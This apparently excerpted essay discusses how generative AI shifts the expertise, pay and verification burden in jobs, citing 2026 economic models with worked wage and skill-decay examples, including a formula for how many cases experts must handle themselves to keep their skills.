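AI may make experts more valuable if its output takes an expert to check, but Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on which tasks are automated. When automation removes the simpler tasks in a job, the remaining work is harder on average, so wages rise but fewer people are qualified. When it removes the harder tasks, less expert workers can do the job and wages fall.

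Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two jobs with much in common. Automation raised the expertise needed for accounting clerks and lowered it for inventory clerks. Computers took over simple parts of the accounting clerk's work, such as routine bookkeeping, and left the problems that called for more knowledge. In the inventory clerk's job, automation removed the more expert tasks and left simpler ones.

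Generative AI could raise or lower the expertise that a job requires. A lawyer whose model drafts routine letters has more time for judging whether the law is right. But if an organisation replaces a skilled letter-writer with a model that writes from approved paragraphs and a clerk who checks names and amounts, the clerk needs less expertise than the letter-writer did. The common claim about supervision describes the lawyer's job well, but an organisation can sometimes design the work to be more like the clerk's.

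The gain in wages is not certain even for work that requires care. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who can do either a careful job or a satisfactory one. Suppose the effort costs her £10 and £6 respectively, and the careful job always succeeds while the satisfactory one succeeds 80% of the time. If she is paid only for success, the firm has to offer at least £20 to make care worthwhile, because care costs her £4 more and raises her chance of payment by 20 percentage points. Now suppose AI reduces the costs to £9 and £2. Both jobs are easier, but care now costs £7 more, so the firm has to offer at least £35.

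The firm may then stop asking for careful work and redesign the job around acceptable output and lower pay, even when careful work would create more value overall. Workers in this model keep their tasks but end up with worse jobs. Fahn and colleagues' key assumption is that AI saves more effort on satisfactory work than on excellent work, which they base on studies of writing and customer support. The assumption may not hold in fields where AI also greatly reduces the effort of careful checking, as Lean has done for proofs.

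### Verification as the scarce resource

In their working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of producing measurable work to fall towards zero, leaving people's capacity to verify it as the main limit on growth. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "Measurability Gap". If firms deploy unverified work, the economy could shift towards producing output that only looks useful.

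Economists have often divided work into routine tasks, which machines can take over, and non-routine ones. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, instead divides tasks into measurable and non-measurable ones. Much of programming, for example, is non-routine, but automated tests make a good part of it measurable. This division fits the cases better. Sumner could supervise a million lines of code because he had tests to measure them against. But a measure can itself be wrong, as it was with Robodebt, where the debts perfectly matched the program's written rule but the rule was faulty.

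Tate and Yang, information management academics in New Zealand, report a similar shortage inside companies. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, they describe people who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, then send it to an expert who needs hours to correct it. Tate and Yang say that the creator used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now reversed.

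The shares alone don't show that reviewers are working harder. If a creator once spent 80 hours and a reviewer 20, and AI cuts the creator's time to five hours, the reviewer's share rises to 80% although she still works 20 hours. Tate and Yang do report that experts are overloaded and sometimes let errors go, but their evidence comes from an industry panel and conversations with organisations.

The broader theory also calls for caution. Catalini and colleagues offer a model, and checking could be expensive today without limiting economic growth. AI may also make checking cheaper, as it did when curl's maintainer began to receive good bug reports. Margondai and colleagues find that experiments support a shift in people's role towards judgement and verification, but that the shift has so far barely appeared in labour-market data.

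### Where the next experts will come from

Reviewers mostly learned to judge work by doing it themselves, often starting with the simple tasks that AI now does well. To use invented figures, suppose a law firm pays a trainee £40,000 a year and her routine drafting is worth £35,000. The firm loses £5,000 a year on her but hopes to gain a capable lawyer. If AI can do the same drafting for £2,000, employing her costs the firm £38,000 a year more than using AI. She may also leave for a competitor once trained, so each firm has a reason to let others do the training. The same problem could arise in any profession where trainees' simple work covers part of the cost of training them.

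Fahn and colleagues summarise three recent models of this problem. Garicano and Rayo study whether apprenticeships remain viable as AI does more junior work. Bárány and Koren show how smaller teams can leave juniors with fewer chances to learn, and Ide examines how automating early-career tasks can interrupt the passing on of unwritten knowledge. Tate and Yang raise a more immediate worry, that when overloaded experts resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who are more willing to trust what the AI wrote.

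People who already have the expertise may need practice to keep it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people learn by dealing with the AI's failures and lose skill when they leave cases to the machine. To stop skill from declining, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much a person learns from a failure, and γ is how quickly skill fades. If φ is 1 and γ is 0.1, people have to handle half the cases themselves when the AI fails in 10% of cases, and 91% when it fails in 1%. For radiology, the paper estimates that people would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the machine.

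That result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper correctly concludes that even if people also learn from checking correct outputs, the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. But the rise may be tiny. If they learn half as much from a correct output, the required share in the example goes from about 15% to 17%.

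The little evidence available on how fast skills fade is inconclusive. Margondai and colleagues note that the Polish colonoscopy study found no significant drop in the number of adenomas found per examination or in the detection of advanced growths, which is hard to explain if the doctors had really lost skill. The Norwegian study found no significant decline. Neither study followed people who had learned their profession with AI from the beginning, and these people will have to replace today's experts.

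An organisation can still work out how much time practice would take. With the earlier figures, if experts did nine tasks in ten by hand, the average would be 56.9 minutes per task, close to the 60 it takes without AI. If they did one in five by hand, the average would be 34.9 minutes. That is worthwhile if it prevents their catch rate from slipping from 90% to 80%, because the missed errors would raise the average time for delegation to 38.2 minutes.
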